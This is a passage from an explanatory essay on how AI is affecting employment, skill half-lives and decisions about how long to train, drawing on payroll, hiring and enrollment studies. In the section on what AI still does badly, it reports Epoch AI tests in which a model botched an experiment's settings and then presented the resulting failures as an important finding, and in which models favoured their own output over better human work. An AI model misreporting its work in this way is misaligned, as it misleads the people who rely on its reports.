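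The Budget Lab's more recent analysis, from October 14, 2026, had similar results. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), it found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the introduction of AI at work.

Three or four years may be too short a period to compare with earlier technologies. Computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces, so one would expect only a modest shift in the first few years, even from a technology that later transformed most jobs. A research review for Brookings starts the computer era in 1984 and the internet era in 1996, and also covers earlier decades. The occupational mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but less than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when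 workers were leaving farms for factories and then moving into offices. The pandemic falls in the middle of that recent period, so the change can't all be due to AI.

An index for the whole economy barely moves when one occupation changes. Software developers hold about 1% of US jobs, so if a tenth of them moved into other occupations, $D$ would rise by a tenth of a point. The Budget Lab's researchers acknowledge that their method might miss a change this small, though it would detect a large change across the economy. The index also can't detect changes within an occupation. It is good evidence against claims that AI has already severely disrupted the labor market, but it gives an engineer almost no help in deciding what to learn.

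### Employment in exposed occupations

Studies of AI exposure come closer to individual jobs. A researcher takes a list of an occupation's tasks and rates whether AI could do each one or speed it up:

$$\text{Exposure}_o = \frac{\text{tasks that AI could do or speed up}}{\text{all tasks in occupation } o}$$

The ratings often come from an AI model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use ratings that GPT-4 produced for the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An occupation's score is the same whether or not anyone in it uses AI, so a high score doesn't show how much the job has changed. Radiology, for instance, seems well suited to AI, yet the Budget Lab's researchers describe radiologists as busier and better paid than ever.

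An occupation's actual use of AI often differs a lot from its exposure. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use, according to the Brookings review. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their tasks they used AI for. Exposure explained some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

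Exposure scores become more useful when researchers combine them with employment records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

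Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. For people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. If 100 young people had worked in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 by June 2026 had these jobs kept pace with the others. There were actually 89, which is 19% fewer:

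$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups of young workers, and a little over half of it is an actual fall in employment. It's easy to confuse with the nearly 20% drop since 2024 in the number of software developers aged 22 to 25, which Tech Times UK took from a different Stanford publication. Earlier versions of the ADP study gave gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusted for conditions at each firm. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

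The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from young people losing their jobs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les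 métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

### Why the employment studies disagree

The American and French studies both found trouble for young workers, whereas the Budget Lab found no link between AI use and employment. The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. As with software developers, hiring can fall without any job losses if fewer people leave. If departures from an occupation of 100 workers drop from 20 a year to 12, employers need to hire only 12 people, and a newcomer's chances of getting in fall by 40%. Employment stays the same, so a study of hiring and a study of employment could reach different conclusions and both be right. This is close to what happened in France.

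Two studies of new US graduates show that findings can depend heavily on the outcome measured. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked instead at unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed did not change this result.

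These findings are compatible, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also start from all recent graduates, so a problem limited to a few majors would be harder to see in their figures.

The data also differ. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Those surveys represent the country better, but they have too few respondents to track people aged 22 to 25 in each exposure group with much precision.

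The hardest problem is that jobs exposed to AI have other things in common. Many are office jobs that people can do from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs, and adds that the more easily people can do a job remotely, the easier it is to automate. If employers have become reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet, hiring would fall in the same occupations even if AI had no effect. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

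Interest rates are another possible cause. Iscenko and Millet, whose work the Brookings review describes, found that ads for exposed jobs began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and around the time rates were rising.

The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains when they control for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths around the pandemic. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

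The evidence is fairly strong that young people in the United States and France are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. The evidence on how much of this difficulty is due to AI is weaker. The best reason to blame AI is that the declines occur where people use it to automate tasks, a pattern that remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, explains that AI can both replace workers and raise demand for labor by making them more productive. It concludes that studies can't yet determine the overall effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

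None of these studies measures job content. A payroll record lists a person's title, age and salary, but not their tasks. Employment can change before the work does. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, points out that firms may adjust their hiring plans before they start using AI tools. In that case, beginners would struggle to get jobs while people already employed kept doing the same work.

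### Keeping a task diary

A diary measures the change directly. Write down the main tasks in the job, record the hours spent on each for two ordinary weeks, and do it again six months or a year later with the same list. The formula for the occupational mix works here too, with hours in place of workers. If $a_{i,0}$ and $a_{i,1}$ are the shares of working time spent on task $i$ at the start and the end, then:

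$$\text{Content change} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \left| a_{i,1} - a_{i,0} \right|$$

The share of the week the engineer spent writing new code fell from 35% to 10%, and the share spent reviewing rose from 20% to 45%. Nothing else changed, so the result is 25 percentage points.

Two ordinary weeks in the same month will also differ, for example because one has a product launch and the other has a public holiday. It helps to compare the first two weeks with each other before comparing them with later weeks. If they differ by 12 points, a change of 15 points over the year is weak evidence that the work has changed.

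The amount of change measured depends on how finely the job is divided into tasks. "Programming" is too broad, because it would hide the engineer's move from writing to reviewing. With a list of sixty tasks, small recording errors would add up to a large apparent change. Eight to twelve tasks is probably about right for most jobs. It also helps to record when a task has changed in kind. Reviewing a colleague's code and reviewing an agent's code both count as reviewing, but a colleague can explain what they were trying to do, and an agent may produce five times as much to read.

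A diary covers one person, whose work may have changed because of a promotion or a move to another team. Since fewer than half of workers in most occupations use AI, two engineers with the same title can have very different weeks. Comparing diaries with a few people at other companies gives a better idea of whether the occupation is changing or just the work at one company.

For someone who already has a job, the diary is the best of the four measures. Job ads come second because they cover employers the worker has no experience with. Students have no work hours to record. Ads and hiring figures for young workers in the occupation are more useful to them, because the ADP results show that beginners' prospects can fall while experienced workers do well.

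### Turning a change into a yearly rate

A change means little without the time it took. Suppose a comparison of diaries shows that 30% of the original tasks, measured by hours, have gone after three years. Dividing by three gives 10% a year, but this would mean that every original task disappears within ten years. It's more reasonable to assume that a constant fraction of whatever is left disappears in each period, as in radioactive decay. If a share $k$ has gone after $T$ years, the rate $\lambda$ and the time until half the tasks are gone, $t_{1/2}$, are:

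$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-k)}{T}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If 30% of an occupation's tasks disappear in three years ($k = 0.3$, $T = 3$), the continuous rate is about 12% a year, which removes about 11% of the remaining tasks over a full year. Half the original tasks are gone in about 5.8 years. If the same 30% had taken twelve years to disappear, the period Deming and Noray studied, the rate would be about 3% a year and half the original tasks would be gone in about 23 years.

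The formula can mislead just after a new tool arrives. The engineer lost ten of forty hours of the old work. If that took a year, the rate is 29%, and at that rate half the original job would be gone in 2.4 years. But only four hours of writing code are left for the agent to take over. For the job to keep changing at the same rate, agents would have to start taking over reviewing, debugging or meetings, which may happen much more slowly or much faster. One way to deal with this is to calculate the rate over the past year and the past three years, and to plan for both.

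Even a well-measured task rate is only a proxy for *skill half-life*, the time in which the extra pay a skill brings falls by half. A skill can stay useful after someone stops doing the task they learned it for. An engineer who stops writing code still uses the ability to read it, now for ten more hours a week. Pay for a skill can also fall while the task remains. If agents enable many more people to review code competently, employers will pay less for reviewing, even if reviewers spend as much time on it as before.

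A worker's total pay doesn't always reflect how fast an occupation is changing, because people keep learning. In Deming and Noray's model of a career, a fixed share of tasks is new each year, which makes some of the worker's knowledge obsolete, while learning on the job adds new knowledge. Pay falls only when the loss is larger than the gain. They cite Horton and Tambe's study of what happened after Apple announced that it would no longer support Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' wages didn't suffer, because they quickly learned other technical skills.

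## How to decide how long to train

The Flash programmers kept their pay because they could quickly replace one skill with another. Students choosing a course have a harder problem, because the school decides what to teach before they start and they usually can't earn anything from what they learn until they finish. A longer course teaches more, but its content has more time to lose value before they finish.

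### Training as an investment that loses value

Workers can compare courses by treating training as an investment. Let $T$ be the length of the course in years, $c$ its yearly cost including lost pay, and $g$ the extra yearly pay the skills would bring today. That extra pay shrinks at a rate $d$ from the day the school fixes the syllabus, so after $t$ years it is $g\,e^{-dt}$. The skill half-life is $\ln 2 / d$. At an interest rate $r$, a dollar received in $t$ years is worth $e^{-rt}$ dollars now.

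The extra pay starts when the course ends, and the costs run until then. The present value of each is:

$$\text{Gain} = \int_T^{\infty} g\,e^{-dt}e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{g\,e^{-(r+d)T}}{r+d}, \qquad \text{Cost} = \int_0^{T} c\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{c\,(1-e^{-rT})}{r}$$

The value of the course is the difference between the two:

$$V = \frac{g\,e^{-(r+d)T}}{r+d} - \frac{c\,(1-e^{-rT})}{r}$$

This assumes that the school fixes the syllabus on the first day of the course and that the student gets a job the day the course ends and never retires. It also assumes that everything in the course loses value at the same rate, and it ignores whatever the student learns later.

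Suppose the interest rate is 4%, a year of study costs $30,000, and each year of study adds $10,000 to yearly pay. A two-year course then adds $20,000 a year at today's value, and its costs have a present value of about $57,700. If the half-life is five years, $d$ is about 0.139 and the present value of the gain is about $78,300, leaving the student $20,700 ahead. The table gives the same calculation for other courses and half-lives. The last column shows the half-life at which each course breaks even.

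| Course | 10-year half-life | 5-year half-life | 3-year half-life | 1-year half-life | Break-even half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $125,400 | −$1,300 | −$61,000 | −$108,000 | 5.0 years |
| Two years | $89,400 | $20,700 | −$14,800 | −$51,400 | 3.8 years |
| Three months | $14,800 | $5,900 | $1,200 | −$4,600 | 2.6 years |
| Three months at half the cost | $18,500 | $9,700 | $4,900 | −$900 | 1.3 years |

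The longest course is worth the most when skills last. With a five-year half-life, the two-year course is the best of the four, and with a three-year half-life, only the short courses make money. If the skill loses half its value every year, all four lose money, though the short ones lose less.

Making a course cheaper can help more than making it shorter. Cutting the course from two years to three months lowers the break-even half-life from 3.8 years to 2.6. Even a course that took no time would need a half-life of 2.4 years, because every $10,000 of yearly gain would still cost $30,000. Halving the cost of the two-year course lowers the break-even half-life to 2.3 years, which is lower than for the three-month course at full price. Learning at work can cut the cost this much because the learner keeps earning.

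For people with good salaries, lost pay is usually the largest cost of training. A US software developer on the median salary of $135,980 who takes three months off without pay gives up about $34,000. If the course raises pay by only $2,500 a year, the skill would need a half-life of about 21 years to recover that loss. This developer would be better off learning at work or finding a course that raises pay by much more.

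The gain is also uncertain. *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that, at the end of 2025, 42.5% of graduates were in jobs that typically don't require a degree. If a four-year student has a 57.5% chance of getting the extra pay, the value of the course at a ten-year half-life drops from $125,400 to about $25,000. That estimate is probably too low, since a degree can raise pay even in a job that doesn't require one. But the risk is a good reason to ask any school, and especially a retraining program, how many of its students get the kind of job it trains them for.

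### Age and the years left to work

Yoram Ben-Porath's "The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings" (1967) contains the best-known economic model of when people train. In this model, people divide their time between earning and adding to their skills. They train most when they are young, because they have more working years left to benefit, and train less as retirement approaches.

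Multiplying the gain in the formula by $1 - e^{-(r+d)N}$ accounts for retirement, where $N$ is the number of years the person will work after the course. Someone with ten years left gets only about 53% of the full gain from a skill with a twenty-year half-life, but about 93% from a skill with a three-year half-life, because most of the gain from the shorter-lived skill comes early.

Age matters less when skills decay quickly. A 55-year-old engineer has almost as much to gain from a short course on a new tool as a 25-year-old, if both expect the same raise. The older engineer probably loses more pay while studying, which is another reason to learn at work. A long course in fundamentals that decay slowly suits the younger engineer much better.

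### How graduates' pay advantage has shrunk

Deming and Noray studied how fast skills have lost value by comparing the pay of US college graduates aged 23 to 50 in census surveys from 2009 to 2017. Computer science and engineering majors earned about 45% more than a comparison group of other majors early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. Business majors' advantage fell from about 38% to 20%. Social science and natural science majors started lower but gained ground, though natural science majors did so partly because many went to graduate school.

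The advantage shrank because of the jobs people held rather than the degrees they had. Among people who worked in computer or engineering jobs but had majored in something else, it fell from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade. It grew for computer science and engineering majors who worked in other jobs. The share of all computer science and engineering majors working in computer and engineering occupations fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, and moves into management outside those fields account for almost all of that drop.

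A fall from 40% to 20% in a decade is a half-life of roughly ten years. At that rate, even the four-year course in the example above pays well, and skills would have to lose value about twice as fast before it stopped paying. Skills may be losing value that fast in some software jobs, but people who advise against degrees because they think skills now expire in a couple of years are assuming a much faster decline than graduates have experienced so far.

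The ten-year figure is only a rough guide. It comes from comparing people of different ages in the same surveys, and the 50-year-olds had studied in a different era from the 25-year-olds. It also reflects what people learned at work, so what they learned at school may have lost value faster. Because the comparison is with other graduates, the figure helps more with choosing a subject than with deciding whether to get a degree.

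Deming and Noray's model of a career shows how much learning at work can matter. Let $H$ be what a worker learns in school, $a$ what they learn in each year of work, and $\Delta$ the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. With a base wage $w$, pay in year $t$ is:

$$w\,\big[H + (t-1)\,a\big]\,(1-\Delta)^{t-1}$$

Suppose someone leaves school with 10 units of skill and learns 1 unit a year. If 5% of tasks are new each year, pay rises by about 20% over roughly a decade and then starts to fall. If 10% are new, pay starts to fall in the second year. To prevent that second-year fall, the worker would have to learn slightly more than 1 unit a year, which may be easier than going back to school.

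Fast change can also make new training more valuable, at least for a while. Deming and Noray found that when computers spread through workplaces in the 1980s, the youngest workers in science, technology, engineering and math jobs gained an advantage over older workers in the same fields. The advantage was close to zero in the mid-1970s, peaked at 24% in the mid-1980s, and fell to 8% by the mid-1990s. So $g$ and $d$ may rise together, which the payback formula ignores. Young workers may not be gaining the same advantage from AI, since they in particular are finding it harder to get hired in exposed occupations.

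### General and vocational education

If general skills lose value more slowly than job-specific ones, people with vocational training should do well at first and worse later. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*, tested this with data from the International Adult Literacy Survey for 11 countries. They measured how the employment gap between people with vocational and general education changed with age. Comparing the two groups' employment rates directly could be misleading, because people who choose vocational education also differ in other ways.

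Suppose 85% of young people with vocational training have jobs, compared with 75% of those with general education, while among people near retirement the figures are 60% and 70%. If vocational students were less employable for some reason other than their training, they should be behind at every age.

Hanushek and colleagues found strong evidence of this kind of trade-off, especially in countries that rely heavily on apprenticeships. They assume that each type of education attracted the same sorts of people decades apart, which is hard to verify. The survey they used dates from the 1990s, so it covers computers but not AI.

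What a course teaches seems to matter more than how long it lasts, so this evidence doesn't favor long courses over short ones. A three-month statistics course can teach more general skills than a three-year apprenticeship. Deming and Noray see the same trade-off within American universities, where computer science and engineering degrees work partly as high-level vocational training.

### The case for long training

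The table treats everything in a course as going out of date at the same rate, which understates the value of degrees. A computer science student may learn a popular software framework that is out of date by graduation, but also learns subjects that have barely changed in decades, such as probability or how to reason about whether an algorithm is correct.

If half of the pay gain from a four-year degree comes from fundamentals with a twenty-year half-life and half from tools with a two-year half-life, the degree has a net value of about $99,000. If everything in it decayed as fast as the tools, it would lose about $89,000. The degree breaks even if fundamentals provide only about a quarter of the gain.

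Specialized skills may also be hard to learn without this foundation. In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2023) sorted 120 skills, kinds of knowledge and abilities by how widely US occupations require them. They then looked for pairs where occupations that need the first skill usually need the second, but not the reverse. For example, if 50 occupations need math, 10 need programming, and 9 need both, then 90% of programming occupations need math, but only 18% of math occupations need programming. The researchers take this kind of pattern to mean that programming builds on math, and they find that math in turn builds on deductive reasoning.

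"Nested" skills, such as programming, depend on more general ones. Other specialized skills, such as repairing, are mostly unnested. Occupations that require more nested skills pay more, but nearly all of this advantage disappears among occupations that demand the same level of general skills. This suggests that employers pay programmers well in large part because the job also takes reasoning and math.

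The evidence on the order in which people learn skills is the weakest part of this research. With simple conditional probabilities, the more common skill in a pair always looks like the prerequisite, even if people don't need to learn it first. Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge that they infer what individual workers do from data on occupations. Their evidence from careers is more direct but doesn't clearly favor long degrees. They analyzed more than 70 million job changes from résumés and found that people moved toward jobs needing more of both general and nested skills, mostly within their first five moves. Survey data suggest that both kinds of skill rise fastest until about age 30. Much of that growth happens after people leave school, so good early jobs may teach general skills too.

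Many people who run AI companies also favor fundamentals. Hassabis counts both math and programming among them, according to The Decoder's *Demis Hassabis urges people to keep studying coding and science*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Jack Clark, who studied literature before co-founding Anthropic, advises young people against "rote programming" and favors degrees that combine many subjects. Neither has data on how quickly fundamentals lose value, and Clark's career is not typical of literature graduates.

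A degree also has value beyond its content. Employers treat it as a sign that someone can learn difficult material and keep going for four years, which remains useful even after the material is out of date. Some jobs, including many in medicine, legally require long training. Students also meet people who may later hire them or start companies with them. In Barber's guide, Eric Jang, who works at the robotics company 1X, recommends building a strong social network to spread risk. Jacob Buckman of Manifest AI is less confident and warns that people's degrees and professional networks may both stop helping them.

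### When the syllabus is already old

Critics of degrees usually object that universities decide what to teach years ahead. That lag makes the figures in the table too favorable to degrees. If the university fixes the syllabus a year before the first class, the break-even half-life for the four-year course rises from about 5.0 years to 5.6.

The objection is strongest against the parts of the degree that go out of date quickly. In the example with two kinds of content, the tools contribute only about $11,000 of value. If they take up half of the four years, the student would be much better off spending two years on fundamentals alone, which would be worth about $173,000. The student could then learn the current tools in a few weeks or months, shortly before starting work.

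Students can't always separate the fundamentals from training in particular tools. Employers might not pay for the fundamentals unless a graduate can also do something useful on the first day, and two years at a university may not count for much without the diploma. But students can often take math, statistics and operating systems early and leave classes on particular AI tools until the final year, so that the skills that go out of date fastest are as current as possible when they graduate. Universities can also update a final-year class while students are in their second year, so a good department doesn't set the content of all four years at once.

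Short courses also let a student look at the job market again after three months and then stop, continue or change direction, an advantage the formula leaves out. A student who leaves a degree halfway through often loses the degree's value as a signal to employers and misses the remaining classes. This flexibility is worth more when the half-life is more uncertain.

### The fall in computer science enrollment

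US students are already making this choice. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges this fall, while overall undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6%. Graduate enrollment in the field fell 10.4%. Enrollment in health majors rose 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges. These figures are preliminary, but computer science enrollment had already fallen at every level the year before.

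Four-year and two-year programs lost almost exactly the same share of students, so students seem to be leaving the subject rather than choosing a quicker way to learn it. If they were mainly worried that four years is too long to study something that changes so fast, four-year programs should have lost a larger share.

AI is only one reason for the decline. When the previous fall's figures came out, the Clearinghouse cited both AI and a drop in international students after federal policies disrupted student visas (Michigan Public, 2026). The drop in international students matters most for master's programs. Some students are also still studying computing outside the major. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes students adding some computer science to other majors. Under the payback model, this is a sensible compromise if they choose the classes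 that stay useful.

Moving to health also makes some sense. On Deming and Noray's measure of how fast the skills in job ads change, computer science graduates go into jobs that score 4.06 on average, compared with 2.52 for medical and health science graduates. The measure probably understates change in licensed occupations, but students who moved from computing to health have probably chosen skills that will last longer.

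Students risk training for a job market that will have changed by the time they graduate. Economists call the resulting cycle a cobweb. Good jobs attract students, who all graduate a few years later and compete with each other, so the next students stay away and employers eventually run short. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that undergraduate computer science enrollment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17% in a year. Enrollment there peaked two years after US hiring of software engineers did. People who started a four-year degree at the hiring peak in 2022 graduated in 2026, when companies were hiring about half as many engineers.

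Students who avoid computer science now could make the opposite mistake. Those starting college this fall will look for work in 2030. They will have chosen badly if hiring fell mostly because the pandemic boom ended, as the timing suggests, and demand recovers while the number of graduates is still shrinking. At Carleton College in Minnesota, for example, 73 seniors are majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors are. Students who give up math and programming altogether will also have made a mistake, because computer science majors have done well in other jobs.

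The students will have been right if agents keep taking over entry-level work and experienced engineers can do the rest. The enrollment figures can't show whether this will happen, because students know no more about 2030 than anyone else.

### A rule for choosing

A worker can first make a rough estimate of the skill's half-life by comparing task diaries or job ads from the past year with those from the past three. Dividing the full cost of the course, including lost pay, by the extra yearly pay it should bring gives the payback time in years. The course is probably worth taking if the half-life is longer than the payback time plus half the length of the course.

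In the example, this rule gives minimum half-lives of 5.0, 4.0, 3.1 and 1.6 years for the four courses, close to or slightly above the exact figures in the table. It's reliable enough when the payback time is three years or less. The full formula is better for longer payback times, because interest matters more.

If the course passes with only one of the two half-life estimates, it makes sense to look for a cheaper way to learn the same thing before looking for a shorter one. It also helps to apply the rule separately to the fundamentals and the tools, because a course can fail as a whole even though its first year is worth taking.

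A course is probably too long if the tools it teaches at the end are already disappearing from job ads, if nobody at the school can say when the syllabus last changed, or if students who leave halfway through get the same jobs as those who finish. If a learner can already do most of the tasks in the job they want, more months in class mainly delay their pay.

A course that is too short is harder to spot, because people often finish it feeling capable. An engineer may get working code from an agent but be unable to tell when the code is wrong or explain why a fix worked. Someone who has to start from the beginning with every new version of a tool probably lacks a prerequisite, which another short course on the next tool won't teach.

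## How to choose what to learn next

Knowing how long a course can last and still pay off doesn't tell a worker what to study. Four steps narrow the choice:

1. List current skills.
2. Find the tasks that AI leaves undone or makes more valuable.
3. Among the skills those tasks need, prefer the ones closest to current work.
4. Check that employers pay for them.

It's best to list abilities rather than tools. "React", a popular toolkit for building web pages, is a less useful entry than "can find out why a page loads slowly", which will still matter when something else replaces React. A task diary supplies most of the list but leaves out skills from school and earlier jobs. An engineer who spent three years handling complaints at a bank knows things about bank customers that most engineers don't.

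Finding the right tasks is harder. Some tasks that AI can't do today aren't worth much, and others will be gone within a year.

### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

A job with 60% AI exposure won't necessarily lose 60% of its value, because in a lot of work the value of each task depends on how well the others are done. For example, a payment page that looks good and loads quickly is worse than useless if it charges customers twice.

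Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to automation. The name refers to the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task drags down the value of the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a simple version. A worker has $h$ hours to divide among $n$ tasks, and each task's quality is $a$ times the hours spent on it. With the hours split evenly, output is:

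$$Y_0 = \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

If machines take over $k$ of the tasks and do each with quality $\theta$, the worker can spread the same hours over the other $n-k$:

$$Y_k = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose an engineer spends ten hours on each of four tasks. Each task has a quality of 1, and output, which is the product of the four qualities, is also 1. An agent then takes over one task and does it equally well. The engineer now has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three, so their quality rises to 1.33 and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.37. Output would still rise if the agent did its task less well, as long as its quality was above 0.42.

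Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Because of it, workers' income can rise when AI takes over part of a job, and exposure scores overstate job losses where tasks depend on each other in this way.

The example overstates the gain. An engineer who reviews code for 18 hours a week instead of 8 won't catch more than twice as many faults. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would go up by 54%, not 137%. Higher output helps workers only if customers want more of it, as with Levie's tenfold rise in demand for software.

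The gains also stop when no tasks are left. Imas points out that a company gains the most from automating the last task in a job, because it then saves the whole salary. Spending $10 million to automate a task is a much better investment when the job has no other tasks than when a person still has to do nineteen more. So Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight different tasks. A reader's comment under the essay adds that such jobs might grow more valuable and then disappear almost overnight. A worker whose week has shrunk to one task that AI can't quite do yet may be well paid but still in a risky position.

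Being better than AI at a task doesn't guarantee keeping it, either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and lets companies give AI a run of neighboring steps, called a chain. In the model, leaving a step in the chain can be cheapest even when people do that step better. Suppose an AI agent writes a code change, then tests for it, then the documentation. Stopping the agent so that an engineer can write slightly better tests may cost more than the improvement is worth. Existing patterns of AI use fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones. Tasks at either end of what an agent does, such as deciding what to build or approving a release, are probably safer to learn than tasks in the middle.

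### Expert and inexpert tasks

How automation affects pay also depends on how hard the remaining tasks are to learn. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when automation removes the easier tasks in an occupation, fewer people are qualified to do what is left, so pay rises and employment falls. When it removes the harder tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

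Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, leaving accounting clerks mostly to solve problems and make decisions, and inventory clerks mostly to count, weigh and stock goods.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
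| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated the expertise each task needs by how rare the words in its description are and how closely those words are tied to one field. The method is crude, since some difficult tasks have plain descriptions, but the ratings do predict which occupations pay well.

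Taxi driving is another example. Thompson, quoted by MIT Sloan, explains that drivers' knowledge of local streets set them apart until satellite navigation automated it. There are now many more drivers, and they earn less.

There may be other explanations for what happened to the clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that companies may have needed fewer bookkeepers because each one got more done. Average pay may also have risen partly because the lower-paid clerks left. Half a million fewer people had these jobs in 2018, so even if removing the easy tasks raises pay, it mainly helps those who can do the hard ones.

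The same coding agent could have opposite effects on different software jobs. For someone making a simple booking app, writing the code used to be the hard part. If agents do it, many more people will make such apps and most will earn little from them, which is compatible with Cherny's forecast of a hundredfold increase. On a bank's payment system, the hard part is knowing what a change will break, and engineers still have to do that when agents write the code. A worker considering a new skill can ask whether someone with a month's training and an agent could do the same work. If so, the skill may be useful, but it probably won't pay well for long.

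### What AI still does badly

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work are a good place to look for these harder tasks, because its staff judged the results by the standard they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models of October met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

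GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In November, Hong found that newer models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

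This suggests learning to frame a question, check that an experiment tested what it was meant to test, choose what to leave out, and tell good work from passable work. These skills are useful in many jobs, but they're hard to learn apart from a specific subject. Someone who knows nothing about experiments, for example, won't notice that a limit in one was set too low.

Gaps like these can close quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The leading score rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, video and web apps.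 The share that AI completed at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% with Fable 5. Some of that rise came from better software around the models.

Even so, AI failed on more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in its October tests. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones.

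A skill can stay useful even after AI can do the task. For someone who approves charts made by AI, it is still useful to know what makes a chart clear, but not which menu commands produce it. Workers can also check how quickly AI is improving at a task by giving it to the current model and to one from six months earlier. If the newer model does much better, it's reasonable to expect the next one to improve again, and to learn the skill only if the benefits will justify the effort within months.

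### How far to move

*Skill distance* is how much the tasks or skills of two occupations differ. The usual reference is "How General Is Human Capital?" (2010), in which Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg compared occupations in Germany by the tasks people did in them. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the weights of task $i$ in two occupations, the distance between them is:

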